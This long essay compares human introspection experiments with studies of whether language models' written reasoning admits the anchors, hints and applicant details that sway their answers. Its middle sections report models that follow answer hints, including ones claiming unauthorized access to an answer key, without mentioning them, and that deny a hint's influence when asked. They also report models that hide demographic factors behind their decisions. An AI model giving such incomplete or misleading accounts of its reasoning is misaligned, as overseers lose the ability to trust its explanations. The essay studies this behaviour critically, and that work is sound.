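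A small anchoring effect may only mean that the model knew the answer. Jhang did not run the planned formal anchoring tests on GPT-6.1 Sol because it had shown too much knowledge of the answers in a preliminary round. Similarly, in another of Wilson and colleagues' studies, an anchor of 1,930 raised estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations only among students who rated their knowledge and confidence as low. Confidence may matter more than accuracy, at least in models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which confidently wrong models could resist anchors, while accurate models with low confidence remained susceptible.

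Telling a model to ignore the anchor does not reliably work. Jhang cites a study by Lou and Sun in which the stronger GPT models still showed anchoring after such instructions, and after prompts to reason step by step. Evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. According to Jhang, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, and another team found less in reasoning models that were negotiating prices. In Kraishan's study, the least affected model was a reasoning model, but longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring. Asking for several weighted estimates instead of one lowered Jhang's anchoring index for Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34, but raised it for gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20.

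### Whether the reasoning names the number

Few studies, if any, have scored whether a model's chain of thought names an anchor as an influence on its estimate. Kraishan and Jhang both measured only the answers. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, asked models about their reliance on context after they had priced a photographed necklace, but the cue was the photograph's setting, not a number. Lee treats the replies as a measure of what a model will say about its reliance on context, not of its actual reliance.

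To verbalize the anchor, a model would have to say something like "the random number probably pushed my estimate up". Mentioning the number in its reasoning is not enough, because many anchoring prompts ask whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor, and a model may mention the number just to answer that question. A model can write the number down and still be anchored by it. Kraishan also instructed models to restate every number in the prompt before they answered, and this reduced the anchor's effect by only about a tenth, a change just short of significance (p = .057).

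Models would allow a better test of sensitivity than people do, because a researcher could run each question repeatedly with and without the anchor to measure its average effect. The researcher could then ask the model how far the anchor moved its answer, and compare its replies with the measured effects across many questions. The average gap would show how much the model underreports the effect, and the correlation would show whether its reports distinguish questions where the anchor mattered from those where it didn't.

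## Hints that lead to an answer

A classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier (1931), which Nisbett and Wilson retell, suggests that people often don't remember where the idea for a solution came from, even though it came from a hint. Unlike an anchor, which shifts an estimate without helping anyone find the right number, a hint can start the train of thought that leads to a solution, or simply give the answer.

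Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory strewn with poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier told them to do it a different way. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. Most people could not find this solution on their own.

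When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion as he wandered around the room. Typically the person thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds. Maier immediately asked how they had got the idea. People gave answers such as "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord and said they had used it.

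Even that third may have been guessing. Maier had another cue, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. Some people saw it before the useful cue, the moving cord. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part, so they named a false cause as well as leaving out the real one. This fits the plausible-cause account, since a weight on a cord looks more like the finished pendulum than a bare cord does.

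The timing is good evidence that the hint helped most of the people who solved the problem, whereas the shop studies could not show such an effect on any one shopper. It is less clear what people were unaware of. Nisbett and Wilson treat them as having seen the cord move, but anyone who had not noticed it would have been unlikely to report it. Nisbett and Wilson caution that this was a single, spatial problem, and that people may find spatial reasoning hard to put into words.

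Their word-association study, in which learning "ocean-moon" made students more likely to name the detergent Tide, largely avoids these difficulties. The hints were word pairs, and nearly all of the 81 students could recall nearly all of them. Yet they explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box".

A student might not have named Tide unless she had both learned "ocean-moon" and grown up with Tide in the house. Her explanation would then be incomplete rather than false, unlike the explanations of people who credited Maier's twirling weight.

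### Hints in a model's prompt

Experiments on models usually use hints that state the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, compare this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and checking whether the student admits to using it. They gave multiple-choice questions with hints to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which both reason at length before answering. Some hints attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, some put it in fake metadata, and some told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system. When the models used a hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

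For the class of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Anthropic also notes that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning. On a harder task, a model might have to write down what it was relying on.

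These results are from 2025, and the models tested have since been superseded. Later tests have mostly used other models and different hints, and some have found much higher rates. *Lie to Me* tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, always with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size.

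DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice the figure Anthropic had reported for it. *Lie to Me* attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Another reason may be that some of Anthropic's hints were correct. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, cited in *Lie to Me*, R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones when solving logic puzzles. When a hint gives the right answer, a model can often write a sound argument for that answer without using the hint.

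The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on the kind of hint and the method of counting. The table shows the share of switched answers in *Lie to Me* whose reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to the Claude judge and to a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models.

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Switched answers | Claude judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
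| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

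The professor's opinion ranks second from the bottom on one measure and at the top on the other. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on what the professor thought. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours B, says it will check for itself, and then presents an argument for B. It has mentioned the hint without saying that the hint affected its answer.

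The rate also differs between the reasoning and the final response. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final responses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its final responses. *Lie to Me* describes this as suppression, but a final response is often a short summary, and a model may leave out the hint for the same reason it leaves out most of its reasoning.

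### Asking the model about the hint

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower rate. The 11 models, tested in December 2025, mentioned the hint in 20.7% of their responses, with rates of 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not comparable with the others because they include every prompt, even those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly.

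After each response, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4% of these trials, the model said it had noticed the hint. But the question came in the next turn, when the model could presumably still read the original prompt. Its answer shows that it could find the hint when asked to look, much as the students could recall their word pairs. This doesn't establish Mehta's conclusion that models deliberately leave hints out.

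The models seem to have acknowledged the hint's influence less often than its presence. In 382 trials of the main experiment, a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and Mehta records a denial in the follow-up for 317 of these. Since nearly all the models reported noticing the hint, most of these denials were presumably about its influence. If so, the denials resemble those of the shoppers, who denied that position had affected their choice.

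Models may also report hints that are not there. Mehta told some models to check each question for hints and report any they found, and counted a report on 68.2% of 220 prompts that contained no hint. The true rate could be much lower, because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata" and so might have counted "I see no hints" as a report.

### The two measures side by side

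The awareness ratio for the students and the mention rate for the models measure nearly the same thing, which is the number of times a cue was reported per answer it produced. For the models, counting the answers a cue produced means subtracting any that would have switched without it.

In the invented example below, 20 of 100 students who have learned the word pair "ocean-moon" name Tide, compared with 10 of 100 who have not. A model answers 100 questions, then answers them again, each with a hint that names an option it did not choose the first time. It switches to the hinted option on 30 questions. When it answers the questions again without a hint, it switches to that same option on 6.

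| | 100 cued students | 100 hinted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the cued answer | 20 | 30 |
| Would have given it anyway | 10 | 6 |
| Gave it because of the cue | 10 | 24 |
| Reported the cue, if reports are rare | 4 | 6 |
| Ratio of reports to influenced answers | 40% | 25% |
| Reported the cue, if reports are common | 18 | 27 |
| Ratio of reports to influenced answers | 180% | 113% |

Without the correction, the model's lower score would be 6 out of 30, or 20%. The corrected ratio can exceed 100%, because some of the reports it counts may come with answers that would have switched without the hint, whereas the uncorrected rate cannot, because it counts only reports that accompany one of the 30 switched answers. Likewise, if 18 students say the word pair influenced them when it influenced only 10, at least 8 of them are wrong.

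Even a ratio of 100% would not show that the reports were accurate, because the ten students who reported an influence could be the ten who would have said Tide anyway. The ratio is also unstable when a cue influences few people. With 81 students and an average effect of 10 percentage points, a typical word pair can have influenced only about eight of them, so four mistaken reports would add 50 percentage points to the ratio. Some of the spread from 0 to 244% that Nisbett and Wilson found may be noise for this reason.

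The correction for models is hardest to make when the hint is correct. A model that got a question wrong may well get it right on a second attempt, and the experimenter could mistake this for following the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and then giving it a wrong hint. It also uses open-ended questions, since a model is unlikely to produce the hinted answer by chance without a list of options.

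When the students were asked an open question, they mentioned their cues less often than even the 2025 models did. But a professor's opinion is a sensible reason for choosing an answer, while the word pair "ocean-moon" is not a reason to name a detergent. On the plausible-cause account, people would also be more likely to mention the professor's opinion than the word pair.

### Incomplete explanations

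Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can leave out the hint without being false. In their own tests of small models, though, the chain of thought did not mention the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers. They reasoned that if a model omits the hint because it is compressing a complicated process into a few sentences, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts.

To test this, they generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. They then estimated the chance that at least one of a given number of these responses would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance was nearly 90% for 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but it stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or was a set of black squares marking an option, the chance hardly rose with more responses.

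This evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each response. The chance that at least one of 16 responses mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, whatever the reason for the omissions. Random mentions could also produce different curves for different hints, although Zaman and Srivastava argue that the curves would then rise in similar ways. If a model mentions a metadata hint only once in 500 responses, the chance of a mention in 16 responses is still about 3%, so the curve would look flat. The test shows that a model can mention the hint, but a user normally sees only one response.

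They also checked whether the written reasoning affected the answer. In many settings, replacing a chain of thought that omitted the hint with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60% of the time. In another test, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when it was unlearned. So the written reasoning often affected the answer, but such reasoning can still give a misleading impression of why the model reached it.

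### Reasoning that the hint steers

The hint might also influence the answer by shaping what the model writes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call this "nudged reasoning". A model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which fact to recall, how to present it, and whether to go back and check. A hint could bias each choice slightly without appearing in the text. This resembles Chapman and Johnson's suggestion that an anchor leads people to recall facts that support it.

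To test the idea, Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made a small DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the suggested answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt without the suggestion and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the professor's answer more often as they included more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

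This shows that the text led to the wrong answer, but not that the hint shaped the text. Macar and colleagues chose chains of thought that ended in the wrong answer, and a chain that reached that answer without a hint might show the same gradual rise. Their word counts are more direct evidence that the hint shaped the text. Across all the chains of thought they collected, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is about to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

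Zaman and Srivastava measured separately how a hint affects the answer directly and how it does so through the model's written reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written with it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all the small models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Some of this effect may be trivial, since the reasoning sometimes states an answer before it ends and the model can copy it. The gradual rise that Macar and colleagues found is harder to explain as copying.

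Which effect was larger depended on the hint. Metadata that gave the answer mostly influenced the model's answer directly, which suggests that the reasoning was largely a justification added afterwards. Black squares mostly influenced the answer through the reasoning text. When Zaman and Srivastava removed the metadata hint but kept the reasoning written with it, that reasoning made the hinted answer less likely in the larger model, Qwen3-32B.

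An explanation can be both incomplete and steered, but the two problems need different remedies. If the model has only left out the hint, adding "a professor suggested B" would repair the explanation. If the hint has steered the reasoning, each sentence might be accurate while the selection of facts is biased. A reader who learns about the professor still cannot tell which facts the model would otherwise have recalled, or where it would have stopped to reconsider.

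### Signs of the answer before the reasoning

A model may also settle on the hinted answer early and then write a justification for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of this in the internal activity of three small open models. They trained statistical tools called probes to predict whether a model would switch to the hinted option, using only its activity before it wrote any reasoning. The probes scored between 65% and 82% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The study used only cases in which a keyword search found no mention of the hint in the reasoning.

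The probe might have predicted the switch by detecting that the model was unsure of the answer and therefore easy to sway, so the prediction doesn't show that the model had already decided. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help cause the switch.

They also tried to distinguish answers that the hint had changed from those that would have matched it anyway, which is like working out which students would have said Tide anyway. A probe reading the model's activity at the end of its reasoning did this better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the hinted prompt and the whole chain of thought. The activity therefore contained information about the hint's influence that GPT-5 nano did not find in the text.

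In one example, Mirtaheri and Belkin tested at different points in Qwen3-8B's reasoning whether a probe could identify the option an expert had recommended in the prompt. The probe was correct 99% of the time at the start and 95% near the end, but in the middle it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. This is some evidence against the idea that the hint steers every step, but it does not rule it out. The hint stays in the prompt, so the model can draw on it again at any point, and the probe reads the model's activity at only one place in the text at a time.

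## Hidden factors in judging job applicants

A job application contains information that should affect a judgment, such as the applicant's qualifications, and information that should not, such as her looks. People judging an application can therefore be right about some influences on their judgment and wrong about others, as participants were in the study by Nisbett and Bellows that Nisbett and Wilson describe.

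In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The file included a letter of recommendation and a detailed report of her interview. The researchers varied five factors independently. Four were facts that the file either included or left out: the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the participant expected to meet her or a different applicant.

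Participants rated how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was, and how flexible she would be with clients. They then rated how much each factor had raised or lowered each judgment. Nisbett and Bellows calculated a factor's true effect by taking the average rating from participants who had encountered it and subtracting the average from those who had not.

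A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. The table shows how closely the participants' reports correlated with the observers' guesses and with the true effects.

| Judgment | Reports and observers' guesses | Reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
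| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The observers did just as well as the participants on intelligence, where their guesses correlated .98 with the true effects, and about as badly on everything else.

Nisbett and Bellows had predicted this pattern. A culture teaches its members fairly clearly what counts as a sign of intelligence, but not what makes someone seem likeable or flexible. They had also deliberately included factors with surprising effects. Earlier research had found, for instance, that people give higher ratings to someone they expect to meet.

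### What the match with observers shows

The participants' reports were no more accurate than the guesses of observers, who could rely only on general beliefs. Nisbett and Wilson therefore saw no need to assume that participants drew on what the psychologist Daryl Bem had called "a fount of privileged knowledge".

Participants and observers made the same mistakes about liking, which supports this view better than their equal accuracy about intelligence does, because a participant might really have noticed that the credentials impressed her. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* objects that the test is confounded if participants' similarity to observers counts as evidence that they lack access to their own cognitive processes.

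The correlations are also imprecise, because each is based on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. For a correlation of .14 from five pairs, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −.85 to .91. Nisbett and Wilson describe the participants' accuracy on the last three judgments as "literally nil", but the data for any one judgment can't establish that. The agreement with observers is less likely to be due to chance, because it was high on all four judgments.

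They found the same agreement in a simpler study of 152 students, who read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a graphic description of the baby's messy crib, but the omission made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the effect the others reported.

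### Accuracy that averages can hide

Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and Wilson's theory could not be falsified. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) explains that they objected because both correct and incorrect reports seem to support the theory. Comparing participants with observers partly answers this objection, because the theory would be hard to reconcile with participants clearly outperforming observers.

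Their more damaging objection is that Nisbett and Bellows compared group averages, which can hide accurate individual reports. Suppose the applicant's looks make Anna like her two points more and Beth like her two points less, and both women report this correctly. The average effect is zero, and so is the average report. An observer who guesses that looks make no difference will match the average report but be wrong about both women.

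Smith and Miller obtained the original data and compared each participant's ratings with her own reports. According to MacCoun, they found small but significant correlations. Participants who said a factor had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. Smith and Miller call this clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes.

"Clear" seems too strong. Each participant had read only one version of the file, so a high rating does not show that any particular factor raised it. Like the students who rated an anchor's influence, a participant may have noticed that her rating was high and inferred that the applicant's good looks had helped. The observers could not do this because they had not seen anyone's ratings. The comparison would have been fairer if they had seen each participant's ratings before guessing.

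Later researchers had each person judge many cases, which makes it possible to estimate what influences that individual. The studies that MacCoun reviews disagree:

- White (1980) asked people how much they liked a series of 32 fictitious people. On three of five traits, reports made straight after each judgment were more accurate than reports made a week later, as one would expect if people remembered something of the process. But *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed White's data and found no evidence that memory of the process improved accuracy.
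- Wright and Rip (1981) had 140 high-school students and their parents rank 32 hypothetical colleges. People described their own preferences significantly more accurately than their relatives did, although the relatives knew them well and had just done the same task.
- Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with factors such as the weather and the day of the week. The women's later ratings of what had affected their mood differed greatly from what the records implied, and observers gave almost the same ratings as the women.

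Nisbett and Ross pointed out that judging many cases has a drawback, because people may learn what influences them by watching their own choices, as an outsider could. They also thought that showing each person one version was closer to ordinary experience, since nobody meets two applicants who are identical except for their looks. That is true, but the lack of such comparisons also helps to explain why people know so little about these influences.

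Johansson (2006) writes in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that the empirical debate soon came to a standstill. Nisbett and Bellows's study is still good evidence that people's reports rely heavily on shared beliefs about causes. It does not show that people have no private knowledge of what influenced them, because averages could not have revealed such knowledge. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* reports more recent experiments in which participants were more accurate about how they had made their choices than informed observers were.

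The objection about averages doesn't justify every report, either. Suppose the 86% of students who said the crib description increased the impact of Updike's scene were right, and it raised their ratings by one point on the seven-point scale. For the average to stay the same, the other 14% would have had to lower their ratings by about six points, the full length of the scale. Many of the 86% were probably wrong, although some may have said what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear.

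### Bystanders who deny the effect of company

Observers and participants made the same mistake in research by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. In many experiments, they found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses are present. In one example Nisbett and Wilson give, people overheard what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure in another room.

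Latané and Darley asked the participants in each experiment whether the presence of other people had influenced them. They asked subtly, directly, tactfully and bluntly, and participants kept saying no. People who had only heard the experiments described in detail also predicted that the presence of others would not affect themselves or anyone else.

As with the shoppers, some of the denials may have been true. Suppose 80 of 100 people help when they are alone, but only 30 of another 100 help when others are present. The presence of others may have stopped as few as 50 people in the second group from helping, and the other 50 could truthfully deny that it influenced them.

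The observers had not failed to help anyone and still got it wrong, so guilt does not seem to fully explain the false denials. Nisbett and Wilson concede that observers, too, may be reluctant to believe that something so trivial could affect whether people help someone in distress.

They also suggest that the effect depends on people being unaware of it, because anyone who knew about it would try to counteract it. This is more plausible for helping than for anchoring. A bystander who suspects that the presence of others is holding him back can go and help, but anchoring persisted even when people were warned about it.

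### Reasons that follow the preference

People can also mistake an effect of their preference for its cause. Nisbett and Wilson studied the halo effect, the tendency for an overall impression to influence judgments of particular qualities. They showed participants one of two versions of an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and was either warm and enthusiastic or rigid and distrustful. Most people who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating.

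Participants who had seen the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent. They said that these traits had made them dislike him. Since the traits were essentially the same in both versions, the participants seem to have reversed cause and effect.

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) asked men to choose between a male and a female candidate for a job in the construction industry. One candidate had more education and the other had more experience, and the researchers varied which one was the man. Participants favoured the male candidate and gave more weight to education or experience, whichever he had more of.

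*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) found a similar pattern when people assessed streetwise and formally educated applicants for police chief. People treated a strength as more important to the job when a man had it than when a woman did.

"He had more experience" may be true, and the person who says it may sincerely believe that it determined their choice. Like Professor Moody's complaint about the pedestrian reference, it looks reasonable by itself. One can detect the bias only by comparing many decisions and finding that the standard changes with the applicant's sex.

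Uhlmann and Cohen also found that people stopped discriminating if they committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex. This suggests that sex influenced the choice by changing what people thought the job required. If the criteria had only been an excuse added after the choice, fixing them in advance should have made no difference. A hint can steer a model's reasoning towards an answer in a similar way.

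### Searching for factors that models do not mention

Researchers who test language models for bias usually begin with factors that they already suspect, such as race. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for suspects. They tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The model had to reason in writing and then accept or reject the applicant. The method works as follows:

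1. Another model reads 30 varied files and proposes factors that might sway a biased human judge. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
2. For each factor, a further model writes two versions of a file, one with the factor present and one with it absent or reversed. For gender, it might change "Neil" to "Neila" or swap the pronouns. A quality check discards factors whose two versions differ in other ways. It removed 42% of the candidates.
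3. The model under test judges the original files. If its reasoning cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the researchers drop that factor.
4. The model judges both versions of each file. The researchers look at the pairs where its decision changed, and drop the factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of them.
5. For the remaining factors, they test whether the decisions changed significantly more often in one direction than in the other.

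The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where the decision stayed the same. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs. In 70 of them the model accepts the applicant only when the factor is present, and in 30 only when the factor is absent. The factor raises the acceptance rate by 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. The test statistic is (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16, and chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 10,000 tries. Because the researchers test dozens of factors, they divide the usual 5% threshold for significance by the number tested.

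To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly filtered out all 40 that the model was told to state openly.

### What influenced the models

The table shows the main unmentioned factors and how much each raised the acceptance rate. Where the researchers tested several versions of a factor, it gives the range.

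| Decision | Factor that helped the applicant | Models affected | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Being female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Being Black, or having a name that suggests it | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Speaking Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loan | Being female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loan | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loan | Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
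| Loan | Writing good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loan | Writing formally | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admission | Being female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admission | Belonging to a racial minority | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but they did not test this. The hiring task used only one job, in software engineering, so the preference for women might not extend to other occupations. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

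The models' explanations resemble those of people who adjust their standards to suit a candidate. In one loan application, a janitor named Andre Thompson reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, citing a suspiciously high income for a janitor and the possibility of fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan and described the same figure as a "strong income level". Gemini 2.5 Flash described a test score of 1130 as a serious obstacle for Christopher Taylor, but wrote that it might not fully reflect the potential of Christina Taylor, whose record was identical.

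A single pair like this doesn't show that ethnicity or gender changed the decision. The researchers left random sampling on and ran each version once, so a model might have reached both verdicts on the same file by chance. In Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, for example, minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 pairs, a net change of about 92 decisions. The p-value that Arcuschin and colleagues report implies that roughly 350 decisions changed in total, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Up to 260 of these changes could be random.

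If a change was random, the model was right not to cite religion as the reason. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed, or about 43 of the 350. Even if all 43 were among the roughly 92 decisions that religion must have changed, the model would have left religion out of its reasoning for more than half of those 92.

### Which influences the reasoning admits

The search discards any factor that a model often mentions, so the results do not show that models usually leave out the factors that affect their decisions. The discarded factors often had much larger effects than those the search kept. In one case in the hiring task, living near the job raised the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, and the model cited location every time its decision changed. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared two related Qwen models on loan applications, about 97% of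 the factors with a significant effect were discarded because the reasoning cited them too often.

The 30% threshold is lenient, since a factor can count as unmentioned even if the reasoning cites it in more than a quarter of the changed decisions. But most factors were far from the threshold. In five examples that the researchers describe in detail, the citation rate ranged from 1.0% to 11.8%. They estimate that a 20% threshold in the first filter would have removed 6% more factors, and a 40% threshold would have kept 5% more.

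Good English affected both loan and hiring decisions, but the models cited it much more often in hiring. In the loan task, three models favoured applicants who wrote well and rarely mentioned it. In a test on hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it in 79% of responses. This fits the plausible-cause account, because language skills are an obvious reason to hire someone but an odd reason to lend them money. Similarly, the women in Nisbett and Bellows's study accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where the real influences were the ones people would expect. For race and gender, another possible explanation is that training taught models not to cite them as reasons.

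Arcuschin and colleagues did not ask the models whether a factor had influenced them, so their study has no direct counterpart to the bystanders' denials. Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to such a denial. It mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models did, and in loan decisions it sometimes described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". That would be a false denial if the detail had changed the decision. But the method counts a dismissal as a mention, so it would discard the factor just as if Grok had said that the detail influenced the decision.

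## Defending a choice one did not make

Studies that compare groups can show that some people's explanations are wrong, but they usually can't show which people's. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005) by asking people to explain choices they had not made.

An experimenter showed each participant photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice. The 120 participants judged 15 pairs each, and for three of them the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected.

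Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the two faces looked quite different, they caught no more than 27%. When they missed a swap, they generally explained why they preferred a face they had turned down seconds earlier. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

Some people cited a feature found only in the face they had rejected. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fit only the face they had chosen, such as her smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Some remarks were so general that they could have applied to either face.

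### Real and false reasons sound alike

Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and swapped ones. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those explanations.

In a follow-up with 80 more people, Johansson made 47 comparisons between 228 explanations of real choices and 163 explanations of swapped ones, covering features such as pauses, laughter and words like "perhaps". Only two showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. When people talked for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen.

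Even if false reasons sound just like real ones, that is only weak evidence that people make up the real ones too. Johansson and colleagues raise this possibility as a "radical reading" of their results without endorsing it. In both cases the person is holding a photograph and describing what is attractive about it, so the descriptions can be equally long, detailed and confident even if only one mentions what first attracted the person.

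### How often people notice

*The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) counts about 60 studies of choice blindness, on subjects from political opinions to financial decisions. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), supermarket shoppers compared two jams or two teas, then tried their favourite again after the researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. But children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the switches in a study cited in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025).

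The detection rate also depends on how researchers count. Someone who has caught one swap will start looking for others. According to *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), the 13% in the original study falls to 8.2% if one ignores everything after a person's first detection. It rises to 26% if one also counts people who said only afterwards that they had noticed.

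*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports several counts from one experiment, in which 32 people each had five faces swapped on a screen.

| What counts as noticing | Result |
|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 27 of 160 (17%) |
| People who reported at least one swap at the time | 12 of 32 (38%) |
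| The same, plus people who described the swaps when asked about problems with the task | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| People who, on hearing that one group had received swaps, thought they were in it | 26 of 32 (81%) |

The last figure may include guesses. Everyone in the experiment received swaps, so there was no control group to show how many people would have said so without them.

### People who notice and say nothing

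Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice a swap but don't mention it. In one computer experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, and in a second, another 23 chose the more attractive of two faces. After 16 of the choices, participants saw a picture for five seconds and then had to explain their choice. Eight of those times, it was the picture they had rejected. An eye tracker measured the size of their pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

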